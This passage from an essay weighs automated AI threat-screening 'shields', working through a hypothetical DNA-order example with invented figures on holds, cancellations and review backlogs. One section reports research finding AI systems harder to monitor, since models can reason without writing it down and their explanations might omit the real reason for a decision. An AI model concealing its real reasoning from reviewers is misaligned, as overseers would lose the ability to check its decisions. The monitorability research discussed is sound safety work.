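
An AI shield would in some ways have an easier job than the older defences. Unlike Patriot's software, an AI could have considered that the Tornado was descending towards a friendly base, and that Iraq was not known to have fired any anti-radiation missiles. It might well have held fire. But the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, so an AI there would have lacked some of this information too.

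Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, warns that real battlefields will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and test autonomous systems. Context also helps only if the AI uses it consistently. A model that changes its answer when a crisis question is repeated might hold one order and release another just like it.

Time could make a bigger difference. Bostrom lists it among the things that determine whether preventive policing can work, along with how visible the preparations are and whether they differ from activities we want to allow. A cyberattack can spread in minutes, but someone making a pathogen probably needs weeks. If a threat takes weeks to develop, a person can spend an hour reviewing each alarm with almost no loss from the delay, so the argument for letting Phalanx fire on its own doesn't apply.

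The number of alarms pushes the owner of such a shield towards automation. If Bostrom's tags raised one false alarm per person per year, officers would have to deal with about 22 million a day. If each officer handled 50 a day, that would take about 440,000 officers on duty every day. Nearly everything they saw would be harmless, so they might start dismissing alarms without looking. Keeping a person in the loop would then cause missed threats even when there was plenty of time to decide.

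### Reviewing an AI that shows less of its work

An officer who wants to know why the shield raised an alarm will probably start with the AI's own explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found that this kind of evidence is becoming less reliable. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

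One of these properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though the paper calls its measures imperfect.

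If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing anything down, it can probably decide the same way whether an order looks suspicious. Its written explanation might then omit the real reason for the alarm. The mathematics result does not show that models hide their reasons, though, and solving a mathematics problem is not much like making a judgment about a laboratory.

Reviewers therefore need the underlying evidence, such as the order itself and the customer's history, and should form a view before they read the AI's. This only partly solves the problem. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer first, and young civilians still abandoned a correct answer for bad advice 18% of the time.

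### A suspicious DNA order

Some companies make DNA to order. Bostrom suggests leaving this work to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Suppose a shield screens the providers' orders and flags one that may be for building a pathogen. It can hold the order for an hour while a specialist reviews it, cancel the order, or cancel it and disable the customer's laboratory.

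All the figures here are invented. The providers receive a million orders a year, one of which is dangerous. The shield flags the dangerous order and 1,000 harmless ones, so a flagged order has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. A dangerous order that goes through does $100 million of harm on average, since most plots would fail but a few would kill many people.

Cancelling the order removes only 90% of the danger, because the plotters might get the DNA some other way. Holding the order for a specialist to review removes 60%, because the specialist recognizes and cancels only two thirds of dangerous orders. Cancelling the order and disabling the laboratory removes 95%.

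The firing threshold needs a small change to compare these actions. Let D be the extra harm that a stronger action does if the order is harmless, and b the extra share of the danger that it removes if the order is dangerous. The stronger action is better if

q > D / (D + bL_M)

where q is the probability that the order is dangerous and L_M is the $100 million.

| Action | Harm if the order is harmless | Danger removed | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the next milder action |
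|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and review | $100 | 60% | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| Cancel | $50,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 600 |
| Cancel and disable the laboratory | $5 million | 95% | 5% | 50% |

At 1 in 1,000, a flagged order is far above the threshold for a hold, so the shield can hold it automatically. Cancelling every flagged order would be better than doing nothing but worse than holding them, because over a year cancellations would cost honest customers about $50 million and prevent only $30 million more harm than holds would. Disabling every flagged customer's laboratory would do $5 billion of damage to innocent people.

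The hold also gives the specialist time to revise q. If the customer cannot explain the order and q rises to 1 in 10, cancelling is clearly right, but disabling the laboratory still is not. The table makes disabling the laboratory look better than it is, because it assumes that doing so causes no harm if the threat is real. Cutting the power might let a pathogen escape.

Someone who fears a pandemic may estimate that disabling the laboratory would prevent $10 billion of harm rather than $100 million, which lowers the threshold for disabling it from 50% to 1%. But once the shield has cancelled the order, officials can take a day to decide about the laboratory, so disabling it automatically prevents only the harm that would happen during that day. If that is one thousandth of the total, and the officials decide correctly, the threshold for disabling it automatically rises to about 91%.

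The formula can also justify almost anything if the potential harm is large enough. Bostrom mentions that governments might attempt extreme measures, such as locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

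A simple count of lives would justify imprisonment on much weaker evidence. If an attack would kill a million people and a wrongful imprisonment counts as one death, the threshold for jailing someone is a one-in-a-million chance that they would carry out the attack. Bostrom thinks at least that share of people might be undeterrable, so the formula would support jailing people at random. It gives sensible answers only if it also considers milder options and the harm of living in a society that treats everyone this way.

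### When a hold becomes permanent

The $100 in the table is an average, and some holds would do much more harm. During an outbreak, laboratories developing a test or a vaccine might urgently need DNA from the pathogen. Their orders would look suspicious, so the shield would tend to delay the people working hardest against the disease.

A temporary hold can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A specialist may lose their job for releasing a dangerous order but risks almost nothing by asking for another day. Backlogs have the same effect. Suppose a software update raises the number of flagged orders to 10,000 a year, or 40 per working day, and three specialists can review eight each. The backlog grows by 16 orders a day. After 20 working days, 320 orders are waiting, and a new one will wait about 13 working days for its one-hour review. By then some customers will have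 given up, so the hold will in effect have cancelled their orders.

The best reply is to decide in advance what happens if nobody acts. Patell and Guest describe a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one party reported a serious violation to the UN Security Council, sanctions returned automatically after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A hold could have the opposite default and expire after an hour unless a named person extended it and gave a reason. The operator could also compensate customers for long holds, so that the people causing the delay would pay for it.

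But plotters could exploit automatic release by flooding the specialists with decoys and waiting for the time limit to expire. The providers could then automatically release only weakly suspicious orders and require a person's consent to release the most suspicious ones. That would bring back some of the risk of permanent holds, but for far fewer customers.

Providers can also avoid much of the harm by choosing when to hold an order. If the DNA takes a week to make, a provider can start work at once and hold only the shipment, so even a two-day review need not delay an honest customer. A hospital would have no such slack if a shield cut off its computers during a cyberattack, and an hour's delay could kill patients.
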